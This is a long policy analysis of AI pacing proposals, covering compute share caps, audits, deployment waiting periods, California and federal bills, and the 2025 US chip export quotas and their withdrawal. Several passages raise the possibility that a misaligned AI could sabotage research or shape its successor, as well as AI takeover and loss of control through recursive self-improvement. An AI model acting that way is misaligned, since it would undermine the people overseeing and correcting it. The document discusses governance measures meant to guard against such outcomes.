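A cap on training runs doesn't limit how much compute a company uses for the experiments that improve the next run. In the second half of 2026, several proposals sought to limit that research directly by capping the share of its own compute that a company may devote to making AI more capable. A share cap doesn't require anyone to guess how many FLOP are dangerous, but someone has to decide which work counts as research and check the company's figures.

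Most of the detailed work comes from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote Plan A. Its main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The group thinks this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress. It wants to lengthen that period to give people more time to make the systems safe. Supporters call this "pacing".

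### The options from August

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways to pace development through domestic regulation.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle, which rules out training. They might still generate training data in advance, and their researchers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models, so the group sees the pause as a stopgap.

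The second option sets two minimums. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. Together, these would cap capabilities research at 5 percent. The company would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on its customers' data, because either would let work done for customers feed into the next model.

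Under the publication rule, regulators wouldn't have to judge whether research counts as safety or capabilities, which is difficult because most research mixes the two and a company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. If the company had to publish its code and results, it would pay the full cost of any capabilities research in this category and share the benefits with all its competitors. But researchers might keep the company's best methods out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The group would therefore set the minimum at about 5 percent at first, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum once the arrangement seemed to work. In its projections, it assumed that the published work would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

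Under the third option, a government would instead control which models help with the research. A company could use an AI system for AI research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since the system finished training. The fourth option would cap risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. The group thinks a well-run version would be ideal, but admits that 1 percent a month is enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

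The AI Futures Project also sees a flaw in any fixed share. Most of the delay it creates comes early, while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather have the delay later, when the danger is greater and the systems could do more of the safety research. A government could tighten the shares as measured capabilities rose.

### From chip logs to a public disclosure

In August, the group disagreed about whether to start strict pacing at once, though everyone supported a trial. By November, Lifland was urging companies to begin as soon as possible (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026). Each company would first report regularly on how it uses its compute, and outside auditors would check the reports.

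Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing AI depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even rules that don't mention compute, such as a wait before a new model may help with research, depend on them. Lifland also gives a reason to limit research as well as large training runs. If researchers keep improving their methods while the runs are on hold, the unused improvements pile up in a "software overhang". Progress could then jump when the runs resume, or someone could steal the methods in the meantime.

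A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explained how the reports could work. A company would first log every job on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip and the hours used. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code, the data, and any AI agent that launched the job. When a model answers a customer, the log would record whether the output later feeds into training. It would usually include the transcript too, but some customers have agreements that bar the company from keeping a record of their conversations.

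The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs into categories. AI systems would do part of the sorting and people the rest. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
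| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The missing 1 or 2 percent is customer use that feeds back into training. With it included, the capabilities total falls from 66 percent before the change to 20 percent after. The 66 percent is higher than the share at OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates used about half its compute for research and training in 2025.

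The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its chip conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A misclassified project that used 5 percent of the compute in that group would have about a 79 percent chance of appearing in any one report. A project that used 1 percent would have only a 26 percent chance in any one report, but more than a 99 percent chance over a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassification from the project's description.

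### How accurate would the audits have to be?

Lifland says auditors must check that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't using chips they can't see. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to evade it, but they argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. That figure is a forecast for a system that companies have yet to build, so it deserves less confidence than a result from trial audits would.

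The effect of a 6 percent error also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the cap allows. A cut from 64 percent would then be threefold instead of 4.3-fold. If the error is 6 percent of the reported research figure, the true share would be at most about 16 percent, which would hardly matter.

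On the first reading, a regulator could not enforce the August option, because the cap is smaller than the error in the regulator's audits. The option leaves only 5 percent for capabilities research, and an error of 6 percentage points could more than double that amount.

Dean and Larsen warn that executives could lie, that staff could mislead their own leaders, and that a company could satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. They would start by adding the disclosures to the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them to a channel that carries real legal liability, such as financial reports. A chief executive who could be punished for a false figure would have good reason to pay for thorough internal checks.

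### What counts as capabilities research?

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose three tests for such a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still slow progress substantially if companies change or relabel their work to avoid it. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

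The easiest definition to apply would count all the computing an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one because companies could use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider removing the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

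This preference for overcounting could hold back safety research, because under a 15 percent cap, any safety project that counts as capabilities research has to compete with the company's most profitable experiments for the same small computing allowance. Dean and Larsen count work with "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety, but they leave room for research whose effects on capabilities are "minimal". A lot of safety research probably falls between those two descriptions.

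Several ordinary activities would be hard to place under their categories:

| Activity | Likely treatment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customer conversations | Count if the company trains on them | It may decide to do so months after reporting |
| Coding assistants for staff | Count if they help with capabilities research | One assistant may work on billing software and training code on the same day |
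| Tests for dangerous abilities | Exempt if they do little for capabilities | The results also show developers what to improve |
| Cheaper ways to run a model | Probably count, as better algorithms | They also lower prices for customers |
| A new coding product | Perhaps exempt, as narrow product work | The company's own researchers may use it too |

In August, the group thought a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, and preferred to make companies publish their work. The November plan depends more heavily on separating the two. It gives auditors detailed records, but auditors would still have to judge whether a project that serves both purposes should count toward the limit.

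Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. That makes sense for accounting, because misclassifying them hardly changes the total. But these activities can still advance AI, since many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed only a few chips. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with 2 million H100-equivalents would still have 300,000 for research, so the cap would restrict its large-scale tests and automated researchers more than its supply of new ideas.

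### How much time would a 15 percent cap gain?

Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, their blog version of the plan, that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough. It probably comes from the group's own AI Futures Model, which the group had used to project the effects of its August options.

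Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Cutting capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of compute is a 4.3-fold cut. If the company's total compute triples each year, its research compute returns to the old level after:

ln(64/15) / ln 3 = 1.3 years

The table shows this for a company that starts with 2 million H100-equivalents. The last column gives the share that would keep research compute at its level just after the cut.

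| Time since the cut | Total compute | Research without a cap | Research at 15% | Share needed to hold research flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 million | 1.28 million | 0.30 million | 15% |
| 6 months | 3.5 million | 2.2 million | 0.52 million | 8.7% |
| 1 year | 6 million | 3.8 million | 0.90 million | 5% |
| 1.3 years | 8.5 million | 5.5 million | 1.28 million | 3.5% |
| 2 years | 18 million | 11.5 million | 2.7 million | 1.7% |

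The cap still has an effect after 1.3 years, because without it the company would have 4.3 times as much research compute at every later date. But research compute returns to its old growth rate, staying 1.3 years behind where it would have been. The lag would be about a year if compute grew about fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently has, and about 1.6 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

AI progress would fall behind more gradually, because researchers keep what they learned before the cut. Suppose that progress depends on all the research compute a company has ever used, and that this total had also been tripling each year. The delay would then be about eight months after the first year, would reach a year after the second, and would never exceed 1.3 years. This model is much cruder than the group's, but it suggests that a delay of about a year is plausible even without special assumptions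 about AI building AI.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the same distinction between a one-time cut and slower growth. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. A fixed share doesn't change the growth rate after the initial cut. To slow progress for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total.

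The paper acknowledges that its model excludes the possibility that better software alone could make AI progress accelerate. If that happened, the delay could be shorter or longer than calculated. The cap would also cover the compute that runs automated researchers, so a company could run 4.3 times fewer of them at first, but each efficiency improvement would let it run more on the same chips.

The cut would also be easy to reverse. Once released from the cap, a company could move the chips serving customers back to research, returning to 64 percent and more than quadrupling its research compute almost at once. Larsen and Dean think the extra year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put Plan A or a longer pause in place.

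### Would a waiting period work better?

The main alternative is to make companies wait before they use a new model in their own research. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use to reallocating compute. Replying in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge share caps to be about as good or slightly better, though they expect they might change their minds. Ideally, they would combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

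In the August projections, too, a nine-month wait allowed faster progress than the compute minimums at first and slower progress once AI systems became highly capable. Sceptics may also accept a wait more readily, since anyone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect the rule to do very little harm. A wait would also let the public use a model before that model helped to build the next one, and it would delay when a misaligned AI could sabotage research or shape its successor.

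A waiting period has the same definition problem, because auditors must still be able to tell whether a model is helping with AI research. It could also be combined with other measures. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, recommends preparing three kinds of measures and using them in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and direct limits on the speed of progress. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but says they also look fairly easy to game. The audit problems above support that concern.

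### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

California has gone furthest toward making the idea law, but only with a bill. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

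On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker proposed the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest labs can devote to AI systems that build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model in-house to train another. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter and could change them. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them.

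The companies would publish monthly reports on their use of compute, and independent evaluators would verify them. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's press release, adds that the reports would show how much compute went to reducing risk, to research and development, and to serving customers. The emergency office could also require a minimum share of compute for reducing risk. This is close to the AI Futures Project's design, except that the reports would be monthly instead of every two weeks.

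The two accounts differ on how automatic the cap would be. Focal News writes that companies "would face" one, while Data Governance Signal describes limits that the office could impose after making regulatory findings and reviewing less burdensome options. Neither gives a percentage. If Data Governance Signal is right, the bill would allow the office to set a cap, and the bill's effect would depend on how readily the office did so. The legislature has not yet considered the bill, and its text could change.

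The bill is part of a wider package. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards, more human oversight and plans for emergency shutdowns. A moratorium would be stricter than a share cap, unless the office set the share at zero.

Quarterly review could fix the main weakness of a fixed share, but only if the office cut the share steeply. If a lab's compute triples each year, it grows by about 32 percent a quarter. To hold research compute flat, the office would have to lower the permitted share by about 24 percent every quarter, taking a 15 percent cap to 5 percent within a year. The office could easily fall behind if it had to make new findings and consider less burdensome options each time. Leicht also doubts that oversight through regular reports can keep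 up, because a great deal could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

### What federal proposals would do

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It was probably the basis for the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, by which time a company whose compute triples each year would have about five times as much.

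Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another approach in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on site, and the government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, compared with nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. Amodei opposes a general pause.

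| Proposal | Share limit for research | Wait before a new model helps with AI research | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August | 5% left after the two minimums | Nine months, as an alternative | Private proposal |
| Dean and Larsen | 15% | Auditors could verify one | Private proposal |
| California bill | Yes, no figure reported | Yes, no length reported | Introduced 7 December |
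| SAFE AI Act | Limits on capability growth instead | – | Discussion draft |
| Amodei | – | 60 to 90 days | Private proposal |

### Legal authority, cost and regulatory capture

A state cap would face legal challenges that a federal one would not. Much of the AI industry is in California, but many of the chips are elsewhere, including those at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so a company could argue that California was regulating activity in another state. Congress could also override the bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a Senate draft would displace state AI laws. But Transformer found in December that the three leading federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

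The federal government has wider powers, but it may lack some that it needs. The AI Futures Project believes that the government could already, with little preparation, make companies pace their work. But it acknowledges that some options may need approval from Congress, and that creating an agency able to compel audits may require a new law.

The direct cost of auditing should be manageable. Focal News reports that the cost of independent evaluation under the California bill is not yet settled, but a recent investigation offers a rough comparison. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR spent about $400,000 on AI services while examining one incident involving OpenAI's models. If checking each monthly report from five labs cost that much, the total would be $24 million a year, a small sum for companies that run data centres with hundreds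 of thousands of chips. Reliability is a harder problem, because METR had so many records to read that it relied on AI systems it could not fully trust.

The larger loss is the research that companies would give up. In return, they could use the chips to serve paying customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, that use grows from 19 to 51 percent of compute. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might make such a shift anyway. Whether the shift would be profitable depends on demand for a company's existing models, which would probably weaken if an uncapped rival released better ones.

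David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. That charge fits the California bill less well, because the cap would apply to only five labs and smaller ones could catch up.

Among those five, however, an equal percentage would preserve the companies' relative positions. A lab with ten times as many chips as a rival would still have ten times as much compute for research, and the surest way to get more would be to buy more chips. The AI Futures Project sees equal treatment as a protection against political favouritism, because a government would find it harder to punish one company with a uniform compute rule than with a rule based on assessors' judgements of risk. California's version would weaken that protection if the emergency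 office could set different limits for different labs. Even with uniform limits, the companies would have a reason to lobby the office every quarter.

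## What happened when the United States capped chips by country?

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department capped the number of AI chips most of the world could buy. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was a binding regulation, unlike the treaty drafts and advocacy plans. The Trump administration withdrew it two days before companies had to comply.

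The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, wrote the Framework as an interim final rule, so it had legal force while the public could still comment. According to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

### Three groups of countries

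The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists 18 allies that could buy advanced chips without a numerical limit, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran. Every other country fell into a middle group. Harithas's *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) points out that this group put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen.

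BIS measured the middle group's quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers. A limit in plain FLOP/s would be ambiguous unless it specified the length of the numbers.

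Each middle-group country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would usually approve licences until a country reached its quota, then refuse them. A country could get up to twice as much by giving the US government assurances. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count toward the quota.

There were separate limits for small orders and for companies that met American security conditions:

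| Who holds the chips | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in one middle-group country | 790 million TPP through 2027 | 49,900 |
| An approved middle-group company, in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| An approved cloud company from the US or an ally | 7% of its computing power in any one middle-group country, 25% outside the US and the 18 allies | Depends on its total |

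American cloud companies with approved status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could install up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be outside the allied countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one such country, such as Malaysia. To use the whole 250,000, the company would have to spread them over at least four countries.

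Those 70,000 would not have counted against Malaysia's quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips belonging to approved companies had separate allocations. Five cloud companies of that size could therefore have put 350,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, seven times the national quota. The quota limited how much computing power a country's companies and institutions could own without Washington's approval of the owner.

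Buyers could also get around the cap through small orders, which were exempt from licensing up to a yearly maximum. Ten unrelated buyers, each importing that maximum for three years, would together have acquired about 51,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the national quota.

### Half of one data centre

The national quota converts as follows:

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100-equivalents

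When BIS published the rule, xAI had recently completed a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). That was twice a middle-group country's basic quota for three years. Colossus 2, at its projected size of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would equal the full quotas of 22 such countries.

The quota also stayed fixed while the largest data centres grew. If they kept doubling every seven months, the quota would shrink about 35-fold relative to the largest site over the three years. Harithas calculates that it would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,000 GB300s. Counting chips overstates the loss, because fewer, faster chips can do the same total work, but a country would still have fallen behind everyone without a quota.

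### How BIS justified the levels

BIS based its limits on what it expected the most advanced models to need, and did not claim to know how much computing power was dangerous. According to the preamble, as quoted in The Diplomat, the national quota would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". BIS set the quotas for approved middle-group companies about 12 months behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need, so their allowance rose eightfold by 2027. The government's notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, similarly describes the small-order exemption as covering quantities well below what such models require.

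The national quota would have held a country back less than this suggests. A buyer that put all 49,900 H100-equivalents in a single cluster and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The rule's controls on closed models began at that level. A run the size of Grok 4's 2025 training run would have taken more than nine months.

BIS backed up the chip quotas with controls on models. Approved companies needed permission to train a closed model above the threshold outside the allied countries, or to rent chips for such training to companies based outside those countries. The threshold rose automatically with the best openly published model, since a closed model was exempt if its training had used less computation than it would take to match that open model. This adjustment kept the control from covering models no better than what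 anyone could download, but it also let one powerful open release loosen the rule for everybody. Few later proposals for caps include a similar adjustment.

The stated reason for the caps was security. The preamble cites assessments by American intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the United States also had a commercial motive, which was to make other countries dependent on its AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The conditions for approved companies support that reading, because they required a company to stop relying on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment.

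### What allies, Nvidia and analysts objected to

Many of the complaints came from friendly governments. The excluded countries included NATO members Poland and the Baltic states, as well as Israel and Switzerland. Harithas suggests that the US government left out some partners because it doubted they could stop chips from being resold to China.

A uniform quota also made little sense for countries of very different sizes. *The Parting Blow*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that India and the Solomon Islands would get the same amount. That is about one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 16 Solomon Islanders. India had roughly 3 gigawatts of data centres planned. Malaysia's capacity was projected to reach about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. If 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts, Malaysia's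 quota would have filled around 3 percent of the capacity designed for those chips.

The owners of those sites could apply for approved status, but they had loans to repay in the meantime. Harithas expected many to lease their buildings to American or allied cloud companies, which could get approval more easily. Not all American companies would have gained. Oracle, for example, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit. Some middle-group countries would have been better off, including the United Arab Emirates, where buyers had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip.

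Nvidia objected that the rule covered far more than frontier AI. A source at the company told The National (2025) that it would cover many chips used in gaming, health care and scientific research. The point about gaming is weak, because the rule let exporters ship chips not designed or marketed for data centres to the middle group under a licence exception. But hospitals and universities do use data-centre chips, and only the small-order exemption would have spared them a licence.

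The Diplomat argued that the quotas were outdated within days. DeepSeek had just released a model comparable to the best available, trained on just over 2,000 chips, and a single buyer could import nearly that many each year without a licence. This is a strong argument against using a chip quota to keep a country below a particular level of ability. It is a weaker argument against using one to keep a country a generation behind, since the leading companies can use the same efficient methods on far more chips.

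### The defenders' reply

Few defenders of the rule thought BIS had got every detail right. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) endorsed the security aims but conceded that the rule's complexity worried international partners. It mainly warned that even a short pause in controls could let buyers stockpile chips or smuggle them to China.

The fullest defence of the structure is the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS had restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly over fears of smuggling, and smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. The paper argues that if Washington controlled only the latest trouble spots, smuggling would probably move again, and that quotas for all middle-group countries would leave it fewer places to go. Quotas would also give the United States something to bargain with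 and spare it separate negotiations with dozens of governments.

The same article proposed moving Israel, Switzerland and the remaining European Union countries, including Poland, into the favoured group. It also proposed raising India's quota and dropping the 7 percent limit, which it said added little security on top of the 25 percent limit. It would cut the small-order exemption to about 300 H100-equivalents, because a company could set up several shell organisations and claim the exemption for each. The rule tried to prevent this by counting chips towards the ultimate parent company, but that works only if BIS can identify that parent.

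No one knows how much smuggling the quotas would have stopped. Smugglers moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, which suggests that the quotas' defenders were worried about a real problem. However, many of those chips may have gone through channels that a quota would not have closed, such as false declarations about the buyer.

### Withdrawal before the start date

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Framework and would not enforce it. It said, as others had over the preceding four months, that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with the countries the rule had downgraded to second-tier status. No one ever had to comply with the Framework's quotas, so predictions about their effects remain untested.

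By January 2026, the government appears to have stopped applying the quotas but not yet deleted them from the regulations. When BIS changed its rules on sales to China that month, it amended a paragraph that still had the numbering and heading the Framework had given it.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. The White House order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, lists "continued technological dominance" among its aims, so the goal had changed less than the method. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* describes the programme, based entirely on promoting exports, as an alternative to the Framework.

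### A volume limit on sales to China

A January 2026 rule brought back limits on volume but otherwise loosened controls. President Trump had announced the previous month that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. BIS would review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Newer and faster chips remained off limits.

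The exporter must show that total sales of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped for use in the United States, counting from the product's launch. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, so a sale of that size would add roughly a quarter to the 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025.

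This is a share cap on one product. It grows when American sales grow and stops growing when American customers switch to newer chips. But each eligible product has its own allowance, and the limit does not cover the chips China makes, smuggles in or rents abroad. A Chinese company could stay within the limit and still increase its total computing power as fast as its other suppliers allowed.

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the chips may not go to military users. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. At the same time, President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips with similar specifications,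 according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Even a sale within the 50 percent limit needs a licence, and BIS expected only about 100 additional applications a year. The limit may not have been the main obstacle, since a quota has no effect if the buyer's government wants fewer chips than it permits. On the day the rule appeared, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

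### Limits that the supplier did not share

A supplier's quota is much easier to run than a treaty. BIS would have counted chips as it licensed them, without needing any foreign government's consent. The United States could also credibly threaten to withhold chips, because most buyers had no other supplier for at least a few years. Huawei's AI chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's, and China was not making enough of them to supply other countries.

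But the Framework put no ceiling on computing power in the United States. Chips were in short supply, so any that a Malaysian company could not buy would probably have gone to an American or allied company. The world's total computing power and the size of the largest training runs would have stayed about the same. The quotas might have kept some groups from getting dangerous models, but they offered no protection against a model that an American company failed to control. They would also have increased the American share of the world's computing power, which was already above 70 percent.

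The countries in the middle group got little in return for staying behind in AI. Harithas expected them to comply in public while looking for alternatives, perhaps by jointly building more modest AI technologies or by relying on open models, many of them Chinese. They would have had little reason to help catch smugglers beyond the hope of a larger quota. Mutually accepted limits would give them a better reason to help, because each country's restraint would protect the others.

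The Framework was also easy to abandon. Ending it took only a change of president and one announcement, and the governments it restricted had good reason to welcome its end. American chip and cloud companies, which stood to lose sales, had lobbied against it from the start. Foreign governments had made no concessions under the rule that they could threaten to withdraw if it ended.

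## Do the caps target concentrated power or dangerous systems?

The United States used chip quotas to try to keep most other countries at least a step behind it in AI. Most of the treaty drafts aim instead to stop everyone, including the United States, from building a system that people cannot control. A few proposals also try to prevent any single company or government from dominating the rest. These aims overlap but call for different caps.

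### Stated purposes

Scher and colleagues want to "forestall the development of ASI", or artificial superintelligence, until someone can develop it safely. Aguirre wants to stop earlier, before artificial general intelligence (AGI), and argues that "AGI is not inevitable". *A Narrow Path* would delay superintelligence for 20 years. All these plans treat the system as dangerous whoever builds it, so the same limit applies to everyone.

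The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants to "extend the US AI lead" partly for safety, because it thinks a lead would give the United States "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated AI research. IFP proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, not a compute cap. These measures would not spread power between countries, since the United States already has most of the world's AI compute.

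The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, has two purposes: to keep humans from losing control of superintelligent AI, which the group thinks could kill everyone, and to avoid "an unprecedented concentration of power". The group expects that even if a company's systems obeyed it, a tiny number of people, possibly one, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of the options those systems gave them would amount to taking over the world.

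The group's plans for domestic regulation are narrower. Its August options focus on "minimizing existential risk", and Larsen and Dean want to delay an intelligence explosion. Westover and Sheffield, in related work, mention concentrated power mainly as a reason to exempt customer use from the cap.

| Proposal | Main stated purpose | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | Size of training runs |
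| Aguirre | Prevent AGI | Size of training runs and speed of AI systems |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years | Size of training runs and data centres |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Prevent loss of control and concentrated power | Each country's total compute |
| Larsen and Dean | Delay an intelligence explosion | Share of a company's own compute spent on capabilities research |
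| US chip quotas (2025) | Keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries | Chips sold to each country |
| US rule on H200 sales (2026) | Keep China's computing capabilities below America's | Sales to China relative to American sales |

Only Plan A has concentrated power as a main target. Its quotas apply to countries, so an American company could still buy up most of the American quota.

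### Three firms under three caps

Suppose three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and any chips above a cap go out of use. An absolute cap of 25 units per firm leaves them with 25, 25 and 20. The total falls from 100 to 70, and the largest share falls from 50 percent to 25/70, or about 36 percent.

A 40 percent share cap affects only the largest firm. The other two hold 50 units between them, so the largest firm can keep x units, where:

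x / (x + 50) = 0.4

This gives x = 33.3. All three firms can then double their holdings without breaking the rule, because their shares stay the same.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Total | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 50% |
| Absolute cap of 25 units | 25 | 25 | 20 | 70 | 36% |
| Share cap of 40% | 33 | 30 | 20 | 83 | 40% |
| Share cap of 40%, after all three double | 67 | 60 | 40 | 167 | 40% |
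| Cap on each training run | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 50% |

Suppose building a dangerous system takes 30 units. Under the absolute cap, no firm could build it alone. Under the share cap, A and B could build it immediately, and C could after doubling. A cap on training runs might prevent the system if the danger came from the size of a single run. But A would still have half of all the compute and could run as many copies of permitted models as B and C combined.

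The results change if firms can sell their surplus chips. Under the absolute cap, A and B would have 30 units to sell. C could buy only five before reaching the cap, so the other 25 would have to go to a new firm. Power would then be spread across four equal firms, but the total computing power would be back at 100 units.

A share cap also makes each firm's compliance depend on its rivals. If C closed down after the first cut, A would hold 33 of the remaining 63 units, or 53 percent, without buying any more chips. Two firms cannot both stay below 40 percent, so the law would have to allow an exception unless a new competitor entered the market.

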